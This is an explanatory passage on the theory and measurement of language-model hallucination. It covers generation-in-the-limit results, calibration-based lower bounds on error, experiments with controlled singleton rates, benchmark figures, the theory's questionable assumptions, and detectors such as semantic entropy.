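1. Output the unseen string for which the languages that contain it have the greatest total weight.
2. When the next example arrives, discard every language that lacks it.
3. Double the weight of each remaining language that did not contain the output.

With N languages, the generator makes at most log₂ N errors. Let b be the total weight of the languages that contain the output but not the next example, and c the total weight of those that contain the example but not the output. The generator chose the string with the greatest weight, so b is at least c. The update subtracts b from the total weight and adds c, so the total never rises above N. Each error doubles the weight of K, which starts at 1, so after m errors it is 2ᵐ. K's weight is part of the total, so 2ᵐ is at most N.

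For a collection of a million possible languages, the method makes at most 19 errors. No lower limit can be set from the number of languages alone, because some collections of each size force any generator to make as many errors as the limit allows. No generator can guarantee that its last error will come earlier than this method's.

For an infinite list, a version of the method makes at most 3 log₂ i + 0.72 errors if K is the i-th language, or 60 for the millionth. But a generator cannot always make so few errors and also stop making them early. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a list of worlds that share longer and longer runs of true statements. At the end of each run, the generator must choose between a statement that is true only in the current world and one that is true only in later worlds. The first choice is another error if K is a later world, and the second is a very late error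 if K is the current world. A generator that guarantees an early last error on this list must therefore make errors in proportion to i.

### Letting errors continue forever

A generator may gain variety if it keeps risking errors. In *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) let errors continue forever as long as their share of the output approaches zero. They also let the adversary permanently withhold part of K, much as a real corpus leaves out some true statements.

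Their generator follows a version of Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm most of the time. At rare steps, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it instead outputs the next unused string from a list of all possible strings, whether or not there is evidence that the string is valid. There are only 19 such steps in the first million, but over an infinite run the generator outputs every string of K that the adversary withholds.

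If the adversary reveals a share α of K, a generator that eventually stops making errors can guarantee a lower density of α/2. Strauss and colleagues' generator guarantees the larger of 1 − α and α/3.

| Share of K that the adversary reveals | Guaranteed density if errors must stop | Guaranteed density if errors only become rare |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 45% | 30% |

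Risking errors gives the better guarantee when the adversary reveals less than two thirds of K. When it reveals all of K, errors do not help, and the upper bound is still ½. That bound comes from the ban on repeating earlier examples. If even a small fixed share of the outputs may repeat them, the generator can cover all of K in the limit while its share of errors falls to zero.

The gain would be extremely slow in practice, because with these rare steps, reaching the thousandth string on the list of all strings could take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Trying strings at square-numbered steps instead would allow 999 attempts in the first million steps and also keep the overall share of errors near zero, but nearly all the attempts would be errors if true strings were rare.

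For countable collections, a generator never needs to make infinitely many errors, though doing so may increase its breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues study uncountable collections, which contain too many languages to put in a list. They say that an algorithm β-generates if its long-run share of steps with errors, defined as the limit superior of (errors in the first t steps)/t, is at most β. The adversary must show a new string at every step, so it cannot lower the generator's share of errors by repeating old strings.

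They prove that some collections force infinitely many errors but allow the fraction of outputs that are wrong to approach zero. In a variant of the birthday example with this property, there are infinitely many people, any combination of birthdays is possible, and the k-th person's birthday settles 2ᵏ statements, including the birthday itself. After seeing one statement about someone, the generator can safely output the others until the adversary has shown them all. If it then knows no unseen statement about anyone, it has to guess another person's birthday, and the adversary can make the guess wrong. The adversary can force infinitely many of these errors, but at most 18 in the first million steps.

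If each birthday settled only four statements, the generator would run out every fourth step and could not keep its error rate below 25%. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every rate β above zero, some collection allows an error rate of β but no lower.

Other collections allow no correct output. Suppose again that there are infinitely many people, whose birthdays can be any combination of dates, but each birthday settles only one statement. If the generator has just guessed someone's birthday for the second time, the adversary shows that person's birthday next, choosing a date that differs from both guesses. Otherwise it shows the birthday of the first unseen person on the list, again choosing a date the generator has not guessed for that person. Everyone eventually appears, and every guess is wrong. If birthdays were random, about one guess in 365 would be right.

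Birthdays are therefore easy to audit from true examples but impossible to generate in this game. With the numbered statements, a generator can avoid the false one if there is one, but a detector cannot tell whether there is.

A generator can also have a low error rate over time when most of its different outputs are false. It could repeat one true statement in 99 steps out of 100, for as long as the adversary withheld that statement, and output a new falsehood in the remaining step. Its error rate would be 1%, but nearly all its different outputs would be false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove their results again for generators that may not repeat themselves. Whether or not repetition is allowed, making more errors does not always increase breadth. For any density up to ½ and any error rate above zero, some collection requires at least that error rate and allows no more than that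 density, however many errors the generator makes.

### Missing variety and the calibration gap

Requiring breadth rules out a model that avoids errors by producing very little, as requiring a small calibration gap, δ, does in the statistical theory. The model that only repeats 800 of 1,000 birthdays fails both requirements.

A model can also do well on one measure and badly on the other, because δ depends on probabilities, while breadth depends only on which strings the model can produce. Suppose the model that guesses the other 200 birthdays never guesses 1 January. Its δ is still zero, but it lacks breadth if one of those people was born on that day. Suppose instead that a model repeats the 800 known birthdays in 99.9999% of its outputs and spreads the rest over the correct birthdays of the other 200 people. It has full breadth and makes no errors, but its δ is almost 0.2.

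Kalavasis and colleagues contrast their result with Kalai and Vempala's, which gives a minimum error rate under assumptions about the training distribution. The breadth theorem assumes much less but gives no rate. Under the theorem, a model fails if it could output even one false string, however improbable. In the worlds where at most one numbered statement is false, a model that can output every statement has full breadth and could make the one possible error extremely rare.

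The generation game also has no equivalent of "I don't know", because the generator must output a new string at every step, and any string outside K counts as an error.

The two theories also differ on which facts are hard. The breadth theorem concerns collections in which one possible set of true statements can contain others. This cannot happen with birthdays, the standard hard case in the statistical theory. If the possible assignments of birthdays to infinitely many people form a countable list, a generator can identify the right one in the limit and then produce every remaining birthday without error.

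## Do measured error rates match the predictions?

Unlike the results on generation in the limit, the statistical bounds give a minimum error rate for a model trained on a particular sample. On arbitrary facts, a calibrated model with a large training set should have an error rate of at least about the singleton rate. This is a theorem, so it holds whenever its assumptions do. Experiments therefore mainly show whether actual training comes close to those assumptions, and how far real error rates are from the minimum.

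### What a test requires

To test the predictions, a researcher needs the training set, a count of the facts that appear in it exactly once, an estimate of the calibration gap δ, and a way to label every output as valid or an error. Artificial data make all of this easy, because the researcher writes the list of true statements, decides how often each one appears, and checks the model's output against the list.

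Outsiders usually lack the first item for a commercial model because developers keep most pretraining data private. Without samples of that data, they also cannot estimate δ, and they can often use only the post-trained model. An open corpus solves part of the problem, but a fact can be worded in many ways. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes finding every wording of a piece of knowledge in real text as intractable, and uses synthetic data partly for this reason.

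### Films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on how error rates depend on miscalibration and the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They trained each model on 10,000 facts and then had it generate 10,000 statements. Any statement missing from the full list of true facts counted as an error.

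To vary the singleton rate, Miao and Kearns copied each true fact a random number of times and drew the training facts from the copies. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x copies is 1/x^a. When a is 1, one fact in 100 has more than 100 copies, so a few facts dominate the sample and not many appear only once. When a is 3, only one fact in a million has that many copies, and many more facts appear only once.

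As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the error rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have to err about twice as often. The bound allows this lower error rate because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. If every training fact is a singleton and the model errs half the time, the bound requires a miscalibration of at least 44 percentage points. This figure assumes 99% confidence and a negligible correction for sparsity, and it allows 6 points for chance.

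Miao and Kearns knew the true frequencies, so they could calculate miscalibration as Kalai and Vempala define it. They grouped statements by probability, with each group's lower limit set at 90% of its upper limit. They claim only that the three quantities are related as the theory suggests, because the size of each effect varied with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They did not try to confirm the exact numbers in the bound.

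Some of the bigram models' errors probably come from a limit on what the models can express rather than from missing facts. A bigram model chooses the year by looking only at the genre. If its data contain one drama from 1994 and another from 2008, a thousand times each, it will still give the wrong year half the time. The trigram model's trouble with "her mind" and "his mind" comes from a similar limit. Miao and Kearns report that models with longer contexts made fewer errors but showed the same relationship.

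They also fine-tuned four transformer models from 2019 and 2020 (T5-small, T5-large, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large) on artificial biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer, in one of several wordings. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and made fewer errors.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* warns that its bounds might not apply to documents with several facts. Miao and Kearns avoid this problem by treating each biography as a single unit when counting how often it appears. However, they started from models already trained on other text, so the biographies were not the complete training set.

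### Repeating some of the training data

In a second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns deliberately made models miscalibrated. They trained T5-small normally for two thirds of the run, on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%, and then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose, and the error rate in free generation fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy when prompted for a particular fact, such as someone's birthday, stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repeats.

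The bound uses the singleton rate of the original random sample, so the extra copies do not change that rate. The copies shift probability towards statements the model has already seen, all of which are true. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may then bring up the repeated facts too often.

Repeating examples only at the start of training reduced errors by 8–10% in both GPT-2 models but did not change the final error rate of either T5 model. Repeating examples at the end increased errors in the GPT-2 models. Repeating them at both stages had little or no effect on any of the four models.

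The bound is compatible with all of these outcomes. It implies that a model must be miscalibrated to get its error rate well below the singleton rate, but not that miscalibration will reduce errors.

Miao and Kearns also propose a bound for cases where the true frequencies are unknown. For each group B of statements, let f_B be the share of the training sample in that group and g_B the share of the model's output. They replace miscalibration with

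√(½ Σ f_B ln(f_B/g_B))

and subtract further terms for sampling error. As stated, this inequality fails for a model that only repeats its training sample in the same proportions. Then f_B equals g_B for every group, so the sum is zero, and the model makes no errors even if the singleton rate is close to 100%. The proof treats the groups as independent of the sample, but they depend on a model trained on it. Calculating f_B from a fresh sample would avoid this problem.

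Kalai and colleagues say in their journal article that Miao and Kearns' paper "largely corroborates" the predicted relationship. That is a reasonable claim about the direction of the relationship, but the experiments do not establish the numerical minimum for the error rate of a model trained on web text. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper before it was published.

### Correct answers that nobody supplied

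Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, varied the singleton rate while fine-tuning two much larger open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model had to propose the exact formula of a material, given a set of chemical elements and some desired properties. A singleton was a set of elements that appeared only once in the training data. Water and hydrogen peroxide would count as two examples of the same set, because both contain only hydrogen and oxygen.

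One experiment used training sets with singleton rates from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. It tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same database as the training data, with 16 attempts at each. As the singleton rate rose, the model produced more correct formulas that were absent from its training data, and also more errors.

Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true leaves almost no room for correct new answers. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead suppose that the training data make some unseen candidates more plausible than others, and that each of these has a probability between α and β of being true. For every error among these candidates, the expected number of discoveries is then between

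α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

If every candidate has one chance in four, a model makes one discovery for every three errors.

Their theory also predicts that miscalibration can weaken the link between singletons and discoveries. To test this, they trained gpt-oss-20b three or five times on the same second-stage data instead of once. After the repeated training, its calibration error rose with the singleton rate, while the number of discoveries stayed roughly flat.

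They also checked whether varied training data could explain the main result. In this experiment, every training set had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 sets of elements. At a singleton rate of 0%, each set of elements had two examples. At 40%, 4,000 sets of elements had one example each and the other 1,000 had six each. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate.

These results suggest that singletons make a model more likely to produce new statements, but the experiment does not test the numerical bound. The Good-Turing estimate requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, but the researchers chose the examples to reach a particular singleton rate. That rate therefore no longer estimates how much of the test distribution is missing from the examples. Both models had also gone through post-training before the experiment.

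### Accuracy and frequency in an open corpus

The developers of OLMo, a family of language models, publish its pretraining data, so researchers can count how often a fact occurs. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares these counts with factual recall at six points during training. After 400,000 steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it correctly was 0.93.

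A strong correlation like this shows that rare facts are harder to learn, but it does not confirm the bound, because the questions are about facts in the corpus and the bound covers errors on facts missing from it. If OLMo fails to retain facts that appear once in the corpus, the resulting errors are in addition to those the theorem covers.

A fact's frequency does not fully determine whether a model can use it, either. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* reports that OLMo recognised a fact more readily when the subject of the statement was well known and the object was obscure than when the two were reversed. A model may accept that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but fail to recognise that Raul has a sibling named Diego. When both names were common, the difference was not statistically significant. The theorem does not account for this effect because it treats answers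 to different prompts as independent.

Competition between facts can also cause errors. In experiments that included pretraining from scratch on synthetic data, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* found that the error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of how much more common one piece of knowledge was than a competing one. One such pair is "Happy New Year" and the rarer "Happy Groundhog Day". Both are in the training data, so the singleton rate does not explain why a model would confuse them.

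*LUMOS* (2026) comes closer to the count a test would need. It searches the whole OLMo 2 pretraining mix for exact matches and compares frequent entities with an equal number that appear exactly once. But it counts how often a name appears rather than how often a fact does, and the birthday of a person named in a thousand documents may appear in only one of them. Exact matching also misses other spellings of a name.

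### Measured calibration

The best-known evidence that base models are calibrated comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. Kalai and colleagues reprint its histograms for multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right before reinforcement learning, but matched much less well afterwards.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They grouped the answer options by the probability the model gave them and averaged the difference between that probability and the share that were correct. The table gives this calibration error in percentage points, with the post-trained models tested in their usual chat format.

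| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.6 | 16.7 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5.7 | 10.9 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 4.3 | 24.2 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 4.0 | 13.7 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6.2 | 42.1 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 10.3 | 24.5 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

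Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration error rose by 15.8 points on average, and the chat format accounted for less than 3 of those points.

The result for a base model also depends on how researchers measure its confidence. When they asked the base version of the smaller Gemma model whether an answer was correct and used its probability for "true", the calibration error was 2.1 points. When they asked for its confidence as a percentage, the error was 45.6 points. Base models are therefore calibrated in the probabilities they assign to answers, but not necessarily in the percentages they generate when prompted for their confidence.

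Questions about birthdays and similar facts call for open-ended answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues studied such answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), running more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

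Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model can reduce its loss by correcting its confidence, which is similar to how Kalai and colleagues explain why δ should be small. But to make that correction, the model has to anticipate its likely answer before it starts writing. This is difficult when it works through a maths problem step by step, and even base models were poorly calibrated when they did so. Their most common answer was usually right but made up too small a share of the samples.

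The type of post-training also affected calibration. Among three related versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the one fine-tuned on sample answers were better calibrated than the one also trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Unlike preference optimisation, fine-tuning on sample answers uses the same kind of loss as pretraining.

These studies support the assumption that pretraining produces calibrated models, but they do not measure δ at the theorem's threshold. For a birthday, that threshold is a probability of 1/364, or about 0.27%, but with 50 samples, an answer's probability can be estimated only in steps of 2%. Nakkiran and colleagues also check only the most common answer, whereas δ depends on every answer above the threshold.

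### Current benchmark results

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a public benchmark launched by Artificial Analysis in October 2026, tests commercial models on factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" differs from the generative error rate in the theorems because it is the share of wrong answers among only the responses that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

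Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% correct and a net score of 46. It must therefore be wrong on about 22% of the questions and give a partial answer or none on the other 10%, so its hallucination rate by this definition is about 69%.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gives partial answers or abstains on the rest. Per 100 questions, it makes about 17 fewer errors than Claude Fable 5.1 but gives about 9 fewer correct answers.

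Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it can be wrong on at most 4% of all questions. But its net score is not among the top three, so it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly.

None of these figures tests the theorem, which applies to base models. The models here have been post-trained and can abstain, which can give them a large calibration gap, so an error rate of 4% would be compatible with a singleton rate of 20%. An error rate of 22% does not confirm the bound either, because outsiders do not know how many of the relevant facts appear only once in the training data. The questions are also not a random sample of what the models learned. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

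## Which assumptions fail for real language models?

Benchmark results for commercial models cannot confirm or refute the bounds, partly because those models and their training data violate several of the theorems' assumptions. Kalai and colleagues defend their simplifications by arguing that real conditions are harder, so real error rates should be at least as high as in the simplified setting. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* compares this approach to classification theory, where researchers look for lower bounds that hold even if the data contain no mistakes.

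This defence works for assumptions that make the learner's task easier, such as error-free training text, but not for those that take away something useful. If the theory assumes that facts are unrelated, or that the model can't look anything up, a real model may make fewer errors than the theory predicts.

### Strings without a fixed label

The theory gives each pair of prompt and response a single label, valid or error, but the right label sometimes depends on what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues describe a user who asks about phones and gets an answer about mobile phones, but meant landlines. The same answer would have been right for a user who meant mobile phones. They acknowledge that their definition does not cover such cases, because it takes into account only the prompt and the response, and suggest adding context that is used to judge the response but hidden from the model.

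Suppose a user asks for a person's birthday by name, and 20 people with different birthdays share that name. If any of the 20 dates counts as valid, the model has more ways to be right, and the bound is weaker because its correction k/K rises from 2/364 (0.5 percentage points) to 21/345 (6.1 points). But if each user means one particular person, and all 20 are equally likely, a model that knows every date and picks one at random will be wrong 95% of the time. It could avoid these errors by asking which person the user means.

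In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, without giving any context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". GPT-5 answered that the letters can stand for different things, but then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Kalai and colleagues count all three answers as wrong, although the first part of GPT-5's is true.

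Long answers are often partly true, but a single false date puts a whole biography in E, the set of errors. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 8,573 biomedical questions, instead splits each long answer into single claims and averages their accuracy.

The error rate per claim can be very different from the error rate per output. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies with 20 claims each, and 40 of the 2,000 claims are false, an error rate of 2% per claim. The error rate per biography is 40% if the false claims are all in different biographies, but only 2% if they make up every claim in two biographies. A lower bound on one rate therefore does not determine the other.

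The theorem on arbitrary facts also assumes that the only valid responses are the exact answer and an abstention. But someone who knows only that Kalai was born in autumn can truthfully say so, and that may be all the user needs. A base model that imitates text full of exact dates will seldom give such an answer, but a post-trained model can learn to, so the assumption may exclude a way of avoiding errors.

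Kalai and Vempala also assume that facts stay the same, but a sentence naming a city's mayor can become false after an election. Repetition in the training text does not help, because the old mayor's name may appear there thousands of times. If the answers to 3% of users' questions have changed since training and the model gives the old ones, its error rate rises by three percentage points. The defence still holds here, because a changing world is harder for a model than a fixed one.

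In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a statement is true if the source of the training text could contain it. Das and Srivastava point out that the same training set could have come from many different sources, so the set alone doesn't determine how much a model hallucinates.

Treating statements in the source as true and all others as false can overstate or understate how much of a model's output is false. Suppose 20% of the output is absent from the source, Wikipedia, and a quarter of that is true. The framework's error rate is 20%, but only 15% of the output is false. If another 1% of the output repeats Wikipedia's mistakes, which the framework treats as facts, the actual rate is 16%. Kalai and Vempala reply that they chose this definition for simplicity and could define the true statements separately without changing their results.

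### Training data and questions

Real training text is not error-free. If 5% of the statements in the training distribution are false, a model that reproduces the distribution perfectly will also make false statements 5% of the time. Kalai and colleagues note that models copy conspiracy theories and common misconceptions from their training data, and that post-training reduces some of these errors.

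The defence holds for this assumption, though the formula needs a small change. If a fraction ε of the text is false, and the Is-It-Valid test draws its valid strings from the rest, the same proof gives

err ≥ 2(1 − ε)·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

With ε at 5%, a main term of 20% falls to 19%, so the guaranteed minimum is slightly lower, even though a model that copies the mistakes will make more errors.

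The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that the training examples are independent draws, but web pages often contain text copied from other pages. In the earlier sample of ten documents about six people's birthdays, three people appeared only once, which gave an estimated missing mass of 30%. If another website copied all ten documents, nobody would appear exactly once, and the estimate would fall to zero. If a developer instead kept one document per person, all six would appear once, and the estimate would rise to 100%.

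Neither change affects how often the original source mentions someone new. A calibrated model's error rate still depends on the missing mass, but the singleton rate no longer measures it, so the predicted error rate can be too high or too low.

The theorem for questions also assumes that users' prompts follow the same distribution as those in the training data, but unfamiliar questions can lead a model to give false answers. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No list of names would make the sentence true, and people seldom stop mid-sentence in training text to admit ignorance.

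A change in the questions can also reduce errors. The model that has learned 800 of 1,000 birthdays and guesses the other 200 errs on almost 20% of questions if users ask about everyone equally often. Its error rate falls to about 5% if only 5% of the questions are about the 200 unfamiliar people, but rises to about 60% if 60% are. Users often ask about celebrities, but they also ask about obscure facts because they do not know them, so real questions will not necessarily produce fewer errors.

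Kalai and colleagues also assume that each fact has one fixed wording, and they expect more hallucinations if there are several. If the two documents about Ben in the sample of ten were worded differently, as were the two about Cho, counting strings instead of facts would give seven singletons instead of three, a rate of 70% instead of 30%. The 70% rate applies to a model that cannot tell that two wordings state the same fact, so their expectation holds for that model. For a model that recognises paraphrases, the rate is still 30%, and counting strings would greatly overstate how often it must err.

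### Facts that constrain one another

A model benefits most clearly when the independence assumption fails. OpenAI gives a pet's birthday as an example of an unlearnable fact, but every thoroughbred racehorse in the northern hemisphere has the same official birthday, 1 January. If a training set gives the official birthdays of 1,000 such horses once each, its singleton rate is 100%, yet a model that has learned the rule will make no errors about the next horse's official birthday.

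Most relations between facts are weaker than this, but even pairs of related facts make a large difference. Suppose there are 1,000 people and 1,000 training documents. Each document gives one person's birthday, and each person is equally likely to appear in it. The table shows what happens if some people share a birthday and the learner knows who shares one with whom.

| Relation between birthdays | Expected singleton rate | Questions whose answers the data leave open |
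|---|---|---|
| All independent | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Pairs share a birthday, as twins do | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| Groups of five share a birthday | 36.8% | 0.7% |

The singleton rate stays the same because it counts each person separately. But the documents leave a question about one twin unanswered only if neither twin appears in them, which has a probability of (1 − 2/1,000)^1,000, or about 13.5%. A calibrated model that used these relations would err on about that share of questions in the second case, far below the singleton rate. The defence therefore fails for the independence assumption, because the theorem's minimum error rate doesn't apply to a model that can infer unseen facts.

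Partial clues in the training data reduce errors much less than complete ones. If they narrow a birthday down to m equally likely dates, a calibrated guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/m. Knowing the month leaves about 30 dates, so the guess is wrong about 97% of the time. The error rate falls to 50% only when two dates remain. A model that knows the month can avoid error by giving only the month, but the arbitrary-facts theorem does not account for that response.

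Relations between facts can also expose errors. If a biography gives a birth year of 1947 and a graduation year of 1931, a reader can tell without another source that at least one is wrong. Similarly, if a model guesses the birthdays of the twins Eli and Fay in separate conversations, the two dates will differ 364 times out of 365. A mismatch shows that at least one date is wrong, but not which one. If the model guesses Eli's birthday and then gives the same date for Fay, there is no contradiction.

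These benefits depend on the model using the relations in its data, which real models often fail to do, as in OLMo's trouble with the Maradona siblings. The table therefore shows how far errors could fall rather than the reduction real models achieve.

How much this matters also depends on what fraction of a corpus consists of arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala do not measure this fraction. They only suppose that half of all posts about people's lunches might state a fact found nowhere else, and they present arbitrary statements as only one part of what text contains. Obituaries, minutes of local meetings and personal posts probably contain many such facts, while text about spelling, arithmetic and country capitals does not.

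How predictable a corpus is also depends on whether we count words or whole statements. In the sentence about the woman who ate a tuna sandwich, the word "sandwich" is easy to predict after "tuna", and so is most of the grammar. But the statement as a whole is arbitrary, and one wrong detail makes it false. A corpus can therefore contain many statements that nobody could infer, even if its individual words are highly predictable.

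Arbitrary facts produce a high overall error rate only if they also make up a large part of the model's output. If they account for 10% of a calibrated model's statements, and 20% of those facts are missing from its training data, the resulting errors make up about 2% of its statements.

### Looking things up and checking proofs

The arbitrary-facts theorem assumes closed-book answering, in which the model can use only its training data. Suppose the model that has learned 800 birthdays can also search a register that lists 180 of the other 200 people. If it copies the register's dates and guesses the remaining 20, its error rate falls from almost 20% to 2%. If it abstains on those 20, it makes no errors.

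Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also applies to models that search. The theorem that relates generation to classification does apply to them, because it makes no assumption about how a model works. The recogniser built from the searching model that guesses is wrong only about the 20 people missing from the register, so its misclassification rate is 0.01 and the minimum error rate is about 1.5%. But searching gives the system information that the training data lack. This removes the reason for a high misclassification rate, so the singleton rate no longer sets a minimum error rate.

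Kalai and colleagues warn that when a test gives no credit for abstaining, a model that searches would still have an incentive to guess the 20 missing birthdays.

Retrieval can separate claims that match a source from claims that do not. For this reason, Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must make errors when it summarises or translates a given document. If someone can find the mistakes by comparing the output with the document, a filter can remove them. Kalai and Vempala cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which hallucinations of this kind fell more than hallucinations about the world in general.

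However, a claim can match a source and still be false. The register may contain a typing error, or the search may return the entry for someone else with the same name. If either happens for 2% of the 180 people the register covers, the model makes about four extra errors per 1,000 questions, each with a reference that appears to support it. A missing entry also does not show whether a claim is true or false, because the register may not list everyone.

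A calculator checks arithmetic but not whether the model has chosen the right calculation. If a bakery has 3 trays of 8 rolls and the model enters 3 + 8, the calculator correctly returns 11, but the bakery has 24 rolls. A short program can count the Ds in DEEPSEEK exactly, whereas Kalai and colleagues note that a web search may not help.

With a formal proof checker, the user or the model states a theorem in a formal language, the model writes a proof, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A checker that works correctly rejects every invalid proof, however plausible it looks. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the user intended. If the user wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes, and the model formalises the claim that some prime is greater than 10, the checker will accept a valid proof of the easier claim. A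 rejected proof does not show that the theorem is false, because another proof may succeed. Proof checkers also can't verify facts that don't follow from axioms, such as a person's birthday.

### What working detectors detect

Many practical detectors use only the model and so remain closed-book. They rely on the observation that a model often changes its answer when it is guessing. In 2024, Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published an influential version, semantic entropy, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

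H = −Σ p(m) ln p(m),

where p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. The entropy H is zero if all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more meanings.

The table applies this measure to four ways a model might answer a question about a birthday, assuming a very large number of samples. A simpler check is to ask twice and reject answers that differ, and the last column shows how often this would catch an error.

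| How the model answers | Semantic entropy | Error rate | Errors caught by asking twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the correct date | 0 | 0% | none to catch |
| Guesses evenly among 365 dates | 5.9 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Picks evenly between the correct date and a namesake's | 0.7 | 50% | 50% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Both methods work almost perfectly when the model has no information about the answer. But the first and last rows have the same entropy, so a method that measures only agreement cannot distinguish a well-known fact from a confident error. It detects uncertainty, which indicates falsehood only if the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong.

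In the third row, asking twice catches half the errors but also rejects half the correct answers. The model therefore gives half as many answers, and they are still wrong half the time.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how well asking twice works for real models on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The next table treats asking twice as a detector. Its figures come from the published scores, and rounding could change them by several points.

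| Model | Errors removed | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers as a share of all answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 14% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 14% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 68% | 27% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 8% | 45% → 37% |

Every model's answers became more reliable, so disagreement is a useful sign of error. But about a third of the first three models' errors survived the check, as did two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's. Claude Opus 4.5 had already declined a third of the questions when asked once, so it may have withheld many of its least certain answers before the check began. The remaining errors would then be the ones it tends to repeat.

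Some repeated errors come from a limit on the model's abilities. If DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 and 3 equally often when counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, two attempts would give the same wrong answer half the time. Others come from false or outdated training text.

Classifiers that read a model's internal activations can use more information than its answers provide. But the gains in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* came where a model's answers varied, so these classifiers may also partly detect uncertainty. A finding reviewed in *Masked by Consensus* suggests they would miss confident errors too.

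Dubanowska and colleagues found that such classifiers also transfer poorly to unfamiliar data. High accuracy on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on others, particularly if the test uses random errors instead of the plausible ones a model produces.

Kalai and Vempala consider successful detectors compatible with their theory. Even an extremely capable model would generate falsehoods if its goal were to predict text, but it could contain internal information about which statements were doubtful.

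Calibration error can also be a misleading measure of hallucination. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, reports each model's calibration error as a possible sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that a model that answered every question correctly while reporting 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 100% but would never hallucinate.

Tests of detectors also need correct labels. Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept long, wrong answers, even in mathematics. A detector that correctly rejects such an answer would then appear to have made a mistake.

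### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues write in OpenAI's summary for general readers that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They are responding to the claim, made in some press articles, that nobody can stop hallucination. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* could suggest the same claim, but Kalai and Vempala reject this reading in their introduction.

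However, a model that abstained whenever its answers varied would still repeat a myth or an outdated fact if it gave the same wrong answer every time. To avoid those errors, it would need better information or a much narrower range of questions, like the program with a database and a calculator.

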